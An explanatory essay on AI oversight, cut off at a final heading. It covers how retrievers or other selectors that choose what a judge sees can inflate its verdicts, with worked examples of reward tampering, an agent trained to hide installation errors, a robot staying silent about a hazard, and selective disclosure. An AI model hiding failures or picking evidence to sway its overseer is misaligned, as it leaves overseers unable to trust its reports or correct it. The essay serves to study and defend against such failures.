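# When a learned component chooses what the overseer sees

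## How an overseer's verdict comes to depend on what it is shown

Before people rely on an AI system's work, somebody usually checks it. The checker may be a person reading one draft or a second model scoring thousands of answers. Developers often also use these scores to train the system to produce work that scores well. AI safety researchers call this checking oversight. An overseer is the person or model whose verdict people use to accept, reward or correct an AI system's work. Researchers who study debate call the overseer a judge, and those who study fact-checking call it a verifier.

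Overseers rarely see everything relevant to the work they judge. An AI agent may have read a hundred web pages to reach its answer, while the overseer gets an extract, a summary or a few search results, often chosen by another model. The verdict can then change because the overseer is shown different material, even if the work is the same.

Suppose an AI system has written a long research report on whether a new drug keeps patients out of hospital, and a model judge has to decide whether the sources support the report. The sources contain 200 passages, but the judge sees only five, picked by a learned retriever, a search model trained to rank text by how well it fits a query. The system that wrote the report is the policy, the usual machine-learning term for a model whose behaviour is scored. The retriever is the selector, the 200 passages are the pool, the five passages the judge sees are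 the view, and the judge's decision or score is the verdict.

Real systems come close to this. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for AI-written research reports in which a model checks claims against the web pages that the report cites. Software cuts those pages into chunks of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), an embedding model ranks the chunks by similarity to the claim, and the checker reads only the top two.

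What a judge sees can affect its verdict more than which judge is used. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) kept the prompt and scoring constant and varied only the material shown to the judge. In one case, a user had asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The answering system fetched three passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault in all three runs, which is understandable because the reply is fluent and cautiously worded. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because the first passage contains a price range per square foot.

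The larger test went the same way. On a public collection of claims with labels for whether a source supports them, three judges at very different prices reached a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. So the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it by a wide margin. (Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from control theory failed, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory around them.)

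An overseer's view can leave out steps as well as sources. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares two judges of a customer-support agent. One sees only the agent's goal and final answer, while the other also sees every thought, tool call and result in between. Only the second can catch an agent that reached a correct answer the wrong way. The first also had a false-alarm rate of 0.330, even though its prompt stated that not seeing the steps is no evidence of failure.

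### Optimization pressure and reward hacking

A single mistaken verdict is a minor problem, but the problem grows when a process searches for mistaken verdicts, as training can do without anyone intending it.

Optimization pressure means repeatedly adjusting a component, by training or search, towards a higher score. A developer might have the policy write many reports, then score them and shift the policy's parameters towards the ones that scored well. Or the developer might skip training, generate fifty drafts and keep the one with the highest score. Both procedures favor high-scoring drafts, whether they scored well because they were right or because the judge made a mistake.

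Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the score they can compute. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, and for those outputs a higher r̃ no longer reliably means a higher r*.

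*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) reports on models that learned to answer biomedical questions with a reward from a checker, which compared their claims with the evidence. When the checker's reward was strong, the models began to give extremely short answers, then avoided searching, and finally their language broke down.

It also matters whether the overseer is frozen, meaning that it isn't updated while the selector or the policy trains. Freezing the overseer simplifies training and keeps its scores comparable over time, but it also leaves all its weak spots unfixed, and the component being trained gets as many attempts at exploiting them as the training budget allows.

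### Two ways to raise the same score

Write the judge's score as J(R, V), where R is the report and V is the view. Two things can move it.

Pressure on the policy changes the report R. The report may improve, for instance because the policy corrects a wrong figure. It may also only look better, since the policy can hedge a doubtful claim until no passage quite contradicts it, or adopt a confident tone that the judge rates highly. Either way, the change is in the report, and anyone who reads it closely enough has a chance of finding it.

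Pressure on the view changes V but not R. There are 2,535,650,040 ways to pick five passages out of 200. Suppose six of the passages concern the drug's effect on hospital admissions. Four report a large benefit, and two report that the researchers later corrected the figure downwards. A judge that receives a correction will probably reject the claim, while one that receives the other four and some background will probably pass it, even though every passage it read was genuine. If scores differ at all between views, a selector under pressure to raise them will drift towards the highest-scoring views. Rereading the report will not expose this, because the evidence is in the 195 passages the judge never received.

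The distinction has a history in the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into gaming a badly specified reward and tampering with the process that computes it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) then singled out tampering with the reward function's input. In its toy world, an agent is rewarded for pushing diamonds into a goal area but can instead cover its own camera with little pictures of diamonds. The paper notes that this also blinds an agent that steers by the same camera, which partly deters the tampering. The deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate observations. It is also missing from the running example, since neither the policy nor the retriever needs the five passages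 once the judge has them.

Later work studied the problem with human raters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can send error messages where the user will not see them. A user who takes the absence of error messages as a good sign rates a hidden failure above a visible one, so training on those ratings teaches the assistant to hide failures. The paper's theorems cover policies that optimize how good things look to the rater. They assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, so the assistant can affect what the user sees only by changing that state. The paper explicitly sets aside the case in which the AI system directly controls what the human observes, as a selector does.

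In practice, the two pressures can mix. Retrievers commonly use the claim as the search query, so a policy that learns to word its claims in the vocabulary of passages that support them also indirectly chooses what the overseer sees.

### Why the overseer cannot simply read everything

The obvious remedy is to give the judge all 200 passages. Sometimes that is the right choice, and it is worth working out what it would require before building anything more complicated. However, it faces three obstacles.

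Research agents' records are long. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, depending on the model, agents visited about 96 to 263 web pages on average and took in 0.8 to 2.6 million tokens to write a first report of roughly 2,000 to 5,800 words. A pool of 200 passages is small by comparison. Human experts in the study by Han and colleagues needed an hour and a half per report just to score its overall quality.

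Model judges are faster, but they are billed by the token. When the *DEER* checker handled claims in groups of 20, checking a thousand claims cost $3.46 with full pages and $0.95 with retrieved chunks. Using chunks also lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 91.61 to 87.25, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in the paper's appendix that retrieval maintains or improves accuracy. The hand-labelled test set was small, with 100 claims, of which experts marked only five as unsupported. To compensate, Han and colleagues also tested claims whose numbers or meaning they had altered, and the chosen set-up was right on 88.5% of those. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) also reduces cost by having a small model condense each cited web page before the judge decides whether the page supports the claim.

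The second obstacle is attention, though how much it matters depends on the judge. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small model that chooses between two answers to a long text got 78.0% right at 4,000 tokens and about 20 points less at 8,000. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length, although there were too few of the longest texts for firm conclusions. When Kumar and colleagues placed the true source among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors that judges found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. A builder may therefore decide to tolerate some distraction when the judge is a strong model, but distraction can make a small one's verdict unreliable.

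The third obstacle is that some of the evidence is not in the record and has to be found elsewhere, which would be true even if the overseer could read without limit. Of the claims that Han and colleagues classed as checkable against outside sources, 37.5% carried no citation marker of their own. Where there is a citation, it can only establish that a source agrees with the claim, and the source may be wrong. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) therefore has its fact-checker search for independent evidence, but only for key statements. Showing the overseer everything relevant to claims like these would mean showing it the open web, and any web search returns only a selection of that.

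An evaluator can also combine full reading with these shortcuts. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge the whole research report for most criteria. When the judge compares the evidence, reasoning or synthesis of two reports, it reads only passages that a model found using a graph of each report's claims. The judge requests outside checks only for consequential claims, first in the cited pages and then through a limited search. Its verdicts matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports. That is a respectable result for a judge with a partly selected view, but the reports were ordinary ones, and no selector was being trained to raise the judge's score.

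### Is a selector just another policy?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no need for a separate concept. A retriever trained on the judge's verdict takes an input, produces an output and receives a score, so it is a policy, and everything researchers know about reward hacking applies to it.

This describes the training correctly, but mistakes in retrieval are harder to see than mistakes in the report. The judge's task is to grade the report, so it has a chance to catch a false claim there. It is not asked to check whether the five passages were the right ones, and it grades the report using them as given. When the retriever leaves out the correction to the drug trial, the log shows an accepted report and no retrieval error. A developer who later discovers the mistake will probably suspect the policy or the judge first.

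This is common practice, but there are exceptions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Relevance to Utility*, used feedback from a frozen verifier to train a selector that picks evidence from 25 candidate sentences for a claim about facts in Wikipedia. The selector's reward depends on how much probability the verifier gives to the correct label, so it gains nothing by getting the verifier to approve a false claim. Zhang and colleagues also compared the selections with sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence, and reached an F1 of 78.84 on the test set. When the labels and evidence are known, the selector can be tested separately, like any other policy. In the running example neither is known, and producing them would require someone to read the 200 passages, which the retriever was meant to make unnecessary.

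A bad selection of evidence does not always lead to a bad verdict, because a judge can decline to rule. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test in which judges received only evidence that belonged to other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters declined to rule on all but 43 of 300 claims, and one with 27 billion on all but 21. But irrelevant evidence is easy to recognise as inadequate, and a judge shown four genuine passages about the right drug would not have the same reason to decline.

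Systems differ in how the reward reaches the selector and in the form of the view. Four channels cover most of the arrangements researchers have studied. In retrieval, a search component fetches passages and a model answers or judges from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In summarisation, a model writes a shorter text that the overseer reads in place of the record. In debate, two advocates with opposed interests choose the arguments and evidence that a judge hears. A related design uses a single critic, a model that reads the work and tells the judge what is wrong with it. In recommendation, a system chooses what people see and learns to choose again from their reactions, which carry no information about the items it left out.

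## Trace who chooses the evidence and what rewards the choice

Whichever channel a system uses, a builder can find its selectors by working back from the view that reached the overseer to the full record, listing everything that handles the material on the way, including routine steps. A program that converts web pages to plain text may drop the tables, and a length limit may cut off the end of a long document. Neither is a learned component, but if the converter drops a table whose footnote contains the correction to the drug trial, the judge will never see that correction.

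The next step is to establish what each component can leave out, what its developers trained it on, and whether the verdict reaches its training signal. Comparing a component's inputs with its outputs usually shows what it can leave out. It can be hard to find out what a component from an outside vendor was trained on, and "unknown" is an acceptable entry.

The last question needs the most care, because the judge's verdicts can affect the choice of evidence through people's decisions. Suppose a developer tries four off-the-shelf retrievers and keeps the one with which the most reports pass. Nobody has run a training step, but the developer has still used the judge's verdicts to select the retriever. The selection pressure is weak with four candidates, but an automated sweep over thousands of settings is much closer to training.

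### Five routes by which selection moves a verdict

The risk is most direct when the selector learns from the verdict, as when a developer tunes a retriever to raise the judge's score. Zhang and colleagues used a safer evidence selector, whose reward depended on the correct label. Without labels, the judge's score becomes the reward.

Other selectors, including many off-the-shelf retrievers, learn from a proxy such as relevance labels or clicks. Their mistakes can still favor one side, even though the selectors aren't trained to sway the judge. For example, a passage that corrects the drug trial may rank low every time because it uses terms like "erratum" and "revised estimate" where the claim uses "fewer admissions".

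Outsiders can also influence what a fixed selector chooses by adding documents to its pool. The owner of a web page can plant a document worded to rank highly. Because this optimization happens outside the system, the developer's training logs won't record it.

The policy can also shape its own logs, because it decides which pages to open, which results to save and which commands print their output. Unlike a passage that bad retrieval overlooks, something the policy never recorded isn't in the pool, so even a judge that reads all 200 passages will miss it.

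Finally, verdicts can become later training data. Lang and colleagues point to ChatGPT, whose users rate answers with a thumb up or down without seeing the web pages the model read, and whose privacy policy lets OpenAI train on those ratings. A mistaken approval then turns into a label, and the next judge can inherit the mistake. (Recommenders, which train on user reactions, do this continuously.)

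Applied to the drug report, the list looks like this.

| Component | What it can leave out | What shaped it | Does the verdict reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report-writing model | Pages it never opened or saved | The judge's scores | Yes, in every training round |
| Owners of the web pages | Whatever they prefer not to publish; they can also add text | Their own interests | Only if they can see which reports pass |
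| Text splitter | Context on the far side of a cut | A fixed rule | No |
| Retriever as bought | 195 of the 200 passages | Relevance labels | No, unless someone picks retrievers by pass rate |
| Retriever after tuning on the judge's scores | 195 of the 200 passages | Relevance labels, then the judge's scores | Yes |
| Archive of past verdicts | Reports that nobody sampled | Earlier views | Yes, once a new judge or retriever learns from it |

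The two retriever rows describe the same software before and after one tuning job, so somebody has to redo the table whenever a component starts learning from something new. The components also interact. Although the retriever as bought gets a "no" in the last column, the report-writing model gets a "yes" and can learn to word its claims to exploit the retriever's bias without changing the retriever.

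### Input tampering as a path in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues offer a more exact way to draw such a trace, called a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it optimizes and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. Influencing something can help the agent get reward only if that thing lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

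They use these diagrams to separate two kinds of tampering. An agent may change the reward function itself, either by altering its code or by influencing the feedback that trains it. The second of these is close to the route through recycled verdicts. Or the agent may leave the function alone and corrupt the information that goes into it, which they call reward-function input tampering. The path for that runs

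A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂

where A₁ is an action, Θ₂ is the way the relevant facts translate into an observation, O₂ is the observation and R₂ is the reward computed from it. In the toy world with the fake diamonds, taping a picture to the lens changes Θ₂. The diamonds stay where they were.

For a retriever tuned on the judge's scores, the path is shorter: its choice of passages determines the view, the view affects the score, and the score is the retriever's reward. The retriever as bought gets its reward from a relevance score, which also depends on its choice of passages. The view still affects the verdict, but the verdict doesn't affect that retriever's reward. This is the formal reason for asking whether the verdict reaches the training signal.

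Such a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, as Everitt and colleagues stress, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. If the judge ignored the passages, the diagram would still contain the path, but the path would create no incentive. A selector can also be inaccurate when the path is missing. The retriever as bought, for example, has no incentive to omit the correction but may still omit it.

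Their definition also needs some adjustment for selectors. Input tampering occurs when an agent changes the relationship between facts and observations beyond its intended range of variation. For example, a robot tampers with its input if it tapes a picture to its camera, but not if it turns its head. But a retriever's job is to vary what the judge sees, so its intended range is undefined until a builder specifies it. The builder could require, for instance, that any view containing a trial's result also contain any published correction to it.

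### What training maximises when the overseer sees only part

A diagram shows the possible routes but not what training along them produces. Lang and colleagues worked this out mathematically for a policy that shapes its own record. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs, software infers a reward function from the comparisons, and training then raises that reward.

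Write s for everything that happened in one episode, O(s) for the part the human sees and G(s) for the episode's true value to her. Since she sees only O(s), she has to form a belief about which episodes could have produced it, and she judges by the average of G over those episodes. Call that average G_obs(s). Standard RLHF software assumes that she saw everything, so it infers G_obs where it should have inferred G. Averaging over the episodes that a policy produces turns G into J, the policy's true value, and G_obs into J_obs, the value it appears to have. Training maximises J_obs. (The judge's score J(R, V) in the running example corresponds to J_obs here, and plain J to the quality the score was meant to measure.)

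The gap between the two splits into two errors. The overestimation error E⁺ of an episode is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the same thing in the other direction. Averaged over a policy's episodes, they satisfy

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and its apparent value J_obs are both higher than the reference's. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and its true value J are both lower, meaning that it gives up too much true value to look good. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. A student who spends the whole hour on last week's work, instead of fifteen minutes, leaves the adviser better informed about it but has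 no time left to plan, and so gets less out of the meeting.

Their Theorem 4.5 applies when the observation is a deterministic function of the state. A policy that is optimal by J_obs but not by J must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is optimal by J but not by J_obs. The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so its J_obs − J is larger. That difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so E⁺ must be higher, E⁻ must be lower, or both.

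The step from RLHF to J_obs, which comes before the theorem, assumes unlimited comparison data and a human who errs in a convenient way. The probability that she chooses the option she expects to be better rises smoothly with the expected difference. The authors call these assumptions optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

A retriever directly controls the view, so it falls outside the paper's assumptions. The theorem does not help here, because a retriever cannot change the report, so J is the same whatever it picks and no choice of passages counts as worse. The equation still holds, and with J fixed, every point the score gains must come from more overestimation or less underestimation. A retriever that finds the passage vindicating a correct claim reduces underestimation, which is what a builder wants. One that drops the correction to the drug trial increases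 overestimation. Both raise the score, so a builder cannot tell from the score alone which has happened.

### The agent that hides its error messages

In the paper's example, a software assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 to the user. The agent can stop there or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also hide the error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts a further r. The user sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent either stopped there or failed to install CUDA and hid the failure. The user assigns probability p_H to the second possibility.

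The table gives the resulting values for r = 1 in two of the settings the authors tested. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time and the user's suspicion p_H is 50%. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time and her suspicion is 90%.

| After installing the drivers | True value, first setting | Apparent value, first setting | True value, second setting | Apparent value, second setting |
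|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first setting, the agent should install and log its errors, but hiding them looks better to the user, so training selects for hiding. The apparent value of hiding exceeds its true value by 1.5. All of that gap is overestimation, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation. Hiding looks better than logging whenever p_H, the user's probability that silence means a concealed failure, is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, she would have to be more than 83% sure of a concealed failure before training stopped favoring concealment.

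The second setting shows why making the overseer more suspicious isn't enough. The user is now suspicious enough that hiding errors no longer earns the agent more reward. The installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop, but stopping produces the silent log she distrusts. Training instead favors attempting the installation in the open, which shows her that nothing was hidden even though stopping would be better. This is called overjustification. When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion gets standard RLHF to the right policy, because the agent hides its errors when suspicion is below the threshold and makes a bad attempt in the open when it is above.

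In these tiny worlds with a simulated human, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. This result confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about how often real systems behave this way.

The problem also depends on p_H staying fixed. Lang and colleagues show that if the human knows the policy and reasons perfectly about it, J_obs equals J. In the first setting, a user who knew that the agent always tries and always hides its failures would take a silent log as proof of failure, and the apparent value of hiding would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3. They call this case unrealistic for people. It is even less realistic for a frozen model judge, because its beliefs about how its view is produced stay the same while training changes that process.

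### Correcting for the missing part

One response is to keep the partial view and correct for it. If the learning software is given what the human believes when she sees each log, it can credit her feedback to the episode she had in mind. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings, and it led to the right policy in three, once by luck by their own analysis. It failed in the first setting above. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no comparison of logs can reveal her opinion of each case separately. Even perfect knowledge of an overseer's beliefs can therefore leave her values ambiguous.

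*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) represents people's beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand has grasped the ball", and drops the assumption that people hold probabilities over whole histories. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and approved because the hand seemed to hold a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Software with a model of the raters' beliefs could infer from their approval that they value grasping. The paper is theoretical, and it only proposes that large pretrained models could supply the belief models.

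*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor that reads the agent's full trajectory and writes a critique, which a fixed verifier checks. The monitor receives +c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none and −c otherwise, and the agent receives a penalty for each critique that the verifier upholds. On models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% in reducing deception in role-play. In tasks completed without deception, it beat the strongest alternative by 15.3% on a search benchmark and 39.8% on a shopping benchmark.

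Those are large gains on small models, but the accompanying guarantee is harder to use. It requires a penalty that outweighs what the agent can gain by deceiving, and a verifier whose average score for any trajectory and critique is always off by less than c/2. Nobody can measure the verifier's largest error over all possible text, and training a monitor on the verifier's approval pushes the monitor toward text that produces that error. The verifier also receives the full trajectory, so the method suits records that a model can still read.

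### Suppressed evidence and intent

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that hidden evidence is not always a mark against whatever hid it. The paper studies games in which a human and an assistant want the same thing, but only the human knows exactly what that is, and each may see only part of the world. An assistant interferes with observations if it had another action, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, that would have given the human more information.

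In one of their examples, a user lists the versions of CUDA available to install, some of which won't work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones but can't tell her. It can only remove entries from the list. Its best option is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whatever she picks will work. Each removal hides a true fact, that the version is available, and leaves her better off.

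The puzzle disappears if she knows the assistant's rule, because she can then work out from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best solution without interference when whole policies are considered instead of single actions. The lesson is to give the overseer the selection rule along with the selection. For example, a judge who finds no correction can infer little from its absence if the rule was "the five passages most similar to the claim", but more if it was "the five passages most likely to refute it".

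They also prove that an optimal assistant never needs to suppress anything if it knows nothing that the human cannot see, or if it can send her messages freely. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the second condition, which is that a warning channel is of little use until the overseer treats a message on it as evidence. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf and has privately detected that the shelf will collapse. Its supervisor puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. She values a safe grab at 430 and a hazardous one at −840, for an expected value of +49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, so the robot stays silent and the load falls. She would stop the robot if both sides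 understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard.

Human error can also justify suppression. Emmons and colleagues compare a long manual, which states which of two command options is better and by how much, with a short note that states only which is better. Their simulated reader errs more often when the options seem close in value. In the paper's example, her expected value is 3.93 with the note and 3.86 with the manual, so an assistant acting in her interest would withhold the manual, though the gain is only 0.07.

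All of these results assume that the assistant shares the human's goals, but a retriever tuned on the judge's scores does not. If an audit finds that the retriever dropped the correction to the drug trial, that omission alone is weak evidence that tuning was the cause, because the retriever might have dropped the same passage before tuning. A builder learns more by checking whether, after tuning, the retriever began to drop passages that lower the score.

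## Work out whether true but selected evidence can mislead

A retriever that leaves out the correction to the drug trial shows the judge nothing false, so checking the passages it shows won't reveal the problem. How badly the selection misleads the judge depends mostly on how many passages the retriever could choose from and what it was selecting for.

### The same three passages from pools of different sizes

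Suppose a human judge has to decide whether a claim is true and gives it a 50% chance before seeing any evidence. The pool contains N passages. Each one supports the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. The selector shows the judge three passages, chosen to get the claim approved. If the pool contains at least three supporting passages, it shows three of those. Otherwise, it shows all the supporting ones and fills the remaining places with passages that don't support the claim.

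The judge sees three supporting passages. If she takes them for a random draw, she reasons that this would happen with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 for a true claim and 0.4³ = 0.064 for a false one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the claim is true:

0.343 / (0.343 + 0.064) = 84.3%

But the selector did not draw at random. It produces this view whenever at least three passages in the pool support the claim, and the binomial formula gives the probability of that:

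P(at least 3 of N) = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 3 to N

Here p is 0.7 for a true claim and 0.4 for a false one, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages out of N. For a pool of five and a true claim, the sum is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837. For a false claim, it is 0.317. A judge who knows the rule should therefore believe the claim with probability 0.837 / (0.837 + 0.317), or 72.5%.

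| Pool size | Chance of this view if the claim is true | Chance of this view if the claim is false | What the judge should believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 6.4% | 84.3% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 83.3% | 54.5% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 99.6% | 50.1% |

With 20 passages to choose from (the drug example has 200), the selector can nearly always find three that support the claim, whether or not it is true, so the judge learns almost nothing from seeing them. Builders should worry about the third column, because a judge who approves whenever she sees three supporting passages lets through 6.4% of false claims when the pool is 3 and 99.6% when it is 20. She cannot notice the difference, because what she sees looks the same in both cases.

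The selection rule matters as much as the pool size. Suppose the selector instead shows passages that don't support the claim whenever it can find any. If the judge still sees three supporting passages, all 20 must support the claim. Each supporting passage multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and 1.75²⁰ is about 72,600, so she should be 99.999% sure. Under the earlier selection rule, she should have been only about 50% sure after seeing the same three passages from a pool of the same size.

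The judge could guess the pool size. If she considers 3, 5, 10 and 20 equally likely, she puts the claim at 59%, which is wrong for every one of those sizes. Telling her the size and the rule is better, and telling her how many passages in the pool support the claim is better still. A false claim has 8 supporting passages out of 20 on average, and a judge who learned that count would put the claim at 2%. However, someone has to classify all 20 passages to produce the count, and if a model does it, that model can also affect the verdict.

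The calculation assumes that the passages are independent. If all three repeat one press release, they count as one passage, and even a random draw would justify only 64%.

### When silence gives the withheld evidence away

According to a well-known argument in economics, a selector with an interest in the outcome will end up revealing everything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising.

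Suppose a drug company knows how many hospital admissions its drug prevents per 100 patients, and every whole number from 0 to 10 is equally likely. It can publish the true figure or stay silent, and readers know that it has the figure and wants to look good. If readers took silence to mean the average of 5, every company with 6 or more would publish. Silence would then mean a figure from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.5, so companies with 3, 4 or 5 would also publish. That leaves 0, 1 and 2, with an average of 1, so a company with a 2 would publish, and then so would a company with a 1. Only a company with a 0 gains nothing by publishing, so readers can treat silence as a 0.

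In Milgrom's model, the buyer assumes that anything withheld must be very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) still treats this as the classic result, but notes an extensive literature on cases where the sender can certify only part of the truth.

The argument relies on several assumptions, and a learned selector can break all of them. If the argument did apply to AI oversight, a builder could simply tell the judge to assume the worst about any missing evidence.

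The items must be verifiable. Passages copied word for word from their sources are verifiable if the judge can check the copying. A summary isn't, because the model that writes it can misstate the record as well as omit parts of it.

The receiver must also know what evidence the sender has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a common finding in this literature that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that she has no more. In its example, a hedge fund trades privately for a while before it shows investors its record. Investors don't know how long this period lasted, so a fund with poor early returns can omit them and pass itself off as a younger fund. Similarly, an AI agent that ran twelve tests can report eight as if they were the full set, if nobody else counted the runs.

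Readers also need to know the motive behind the selection. They could interpret the drug company's silence because they knew what it wanted them to believe. A judge who doesn't know whether the developers trained the retriever on relevance or on approvals can't tell whether a missing correction is an accident.

The unravelling argument also assumes that the receiver can adjust her response finely. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies receivers who can't, and cites earlier work showing that this may stop the unravelling. Suppose a regulator approves a drug if she expects its figure to be at least 6, and companies may publish a range instead of a number. If every company with a 2 or more announces only that its figure is "at least 2", and the average among them is 6, she approves all their drugs. A company with a 9 could prove it but has no reason to, because its drug is approved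 anyway, and the drugs with figures from 2 to 5 are approved along with it. The regulator could prevent this by announcing in advance that she will read "at least 2" as "2", but as long as all those companies say "at least 2", approving is a reasonable response. Overseers of AI systems often give accept-or-reject verdicts like this.

Finally, there must be no limit on how much the retriever can show. Even an honest retriever has to leave out 195 passages if it can show only five of 200, so the judge can't infer that the missing passages are unfavorable. She can only ask how it chose the five.

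### When a judge can correct for the selection

A judge who knows that her evidence is the best of a larger set can discount it. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest values from a larger sample with the same number of random ones. It finds that for some kinds of data the selected values are always more useful to a decision maker, and for others they are always less useful.

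Their 2018 working version explains the result with a researcher who takes k measurements and reports only the highest. Each measurement is the true effect plus noise. Taking the highest pushes the reported value up, but an evaluator who knows k can allow for that by raising her standard. Selection then affects her only by changing the shape of the noise. It helps her if the noise has an upper tail no thicker, and a lower tail no thinner, than the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that statisticians use for extreme values. (Formally, if F(x) is the probability that the noise is below x, then −log F must be logconcave. When the researcher reports several values, the condition is somewhat stricter.) If the noise is exactly Gumbel, selection makes no difference to her.

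Normal (bell-curve) noise meets the condition. Very large flukes are so rare that the best of ten draws has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a single draw. Exponential noise, which is never negative and has a long upper tail, does not meet it. A single draw again has a standard deviation of 1, but the best of ten has one of 1.24.

To see how this affects verdicts, suppose good claims have a true value one unit higher than bad ones. The judge sees one score and knows how the selector chose it. She sets her cutoff so that she accepts a fixed share of bad claims.

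| Noise | Bad claims approved | Good claims rejected, random score | Good claims rejected, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 61% | 37% |
| Normal | 37% | 25% | 6% |
| Exponential | 10% | 73% | 75% |
| Exponential | 37% | 0% | 27% |

The last row shows how selection does harm. Exponential noise can only raise a score, so any score below a good claim's true value must come from a bad claim. A randomly chosen score often exposes a bad claim this way, but a selector that reports the highest of ten scores nearly always hides this evidence.

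These theorems don't cover yes-or-no data, such as the passages in the pool-size example, which either support the claim or don't. With such data, selection can help or hurt the judge. A judge who picks the likelier verdict is right 71.6% of the time when she sees three random passages. If the selector chooses the three from a pool of five and she knows its rule, she is right 76.0% of the time, because she sees three supporting passages exactly when most of the five support the claim. Her accuracy falls to 58.3% with a pool of ten and 50.2% with a pool of 20. A judge who mistakes the selected passages for a random draw does worse at each pool size, with accuracies of 65.3%, 52.3% and 50.0%.

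*Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), an earlier paper by the same economists, also works with yes-or-no outcomes. When accepting a treatment is costly enough, the evaluator loses if the researcher picks subjects by how well the treatment works on them, or reports results selectively. She gains if he instead assigns subjects to treatment based on how they would have done without it. So the same data and the same motive can help or hurt her, depending on what he can manipulate.

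Most of these favourable results require the evaluator to know k. Di Tillio and colleagues found that uncertainty about k tends to hurt her, although a selected sample of uncertain size can still be better than a random one. They also found that even an evaluator who doesn't suspect selection can benefit from it if she strongly favours rejection to begin with, because the inflated scores add more good claims than bad ones to those she accepts. A builder should not count on this, because a retriever in training can get better at finding favourable passages while the judge's cutoff stays the same, and a selector that can show the judge many views and keep the one that changes the verdict has no fixed k.

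### People discount too little

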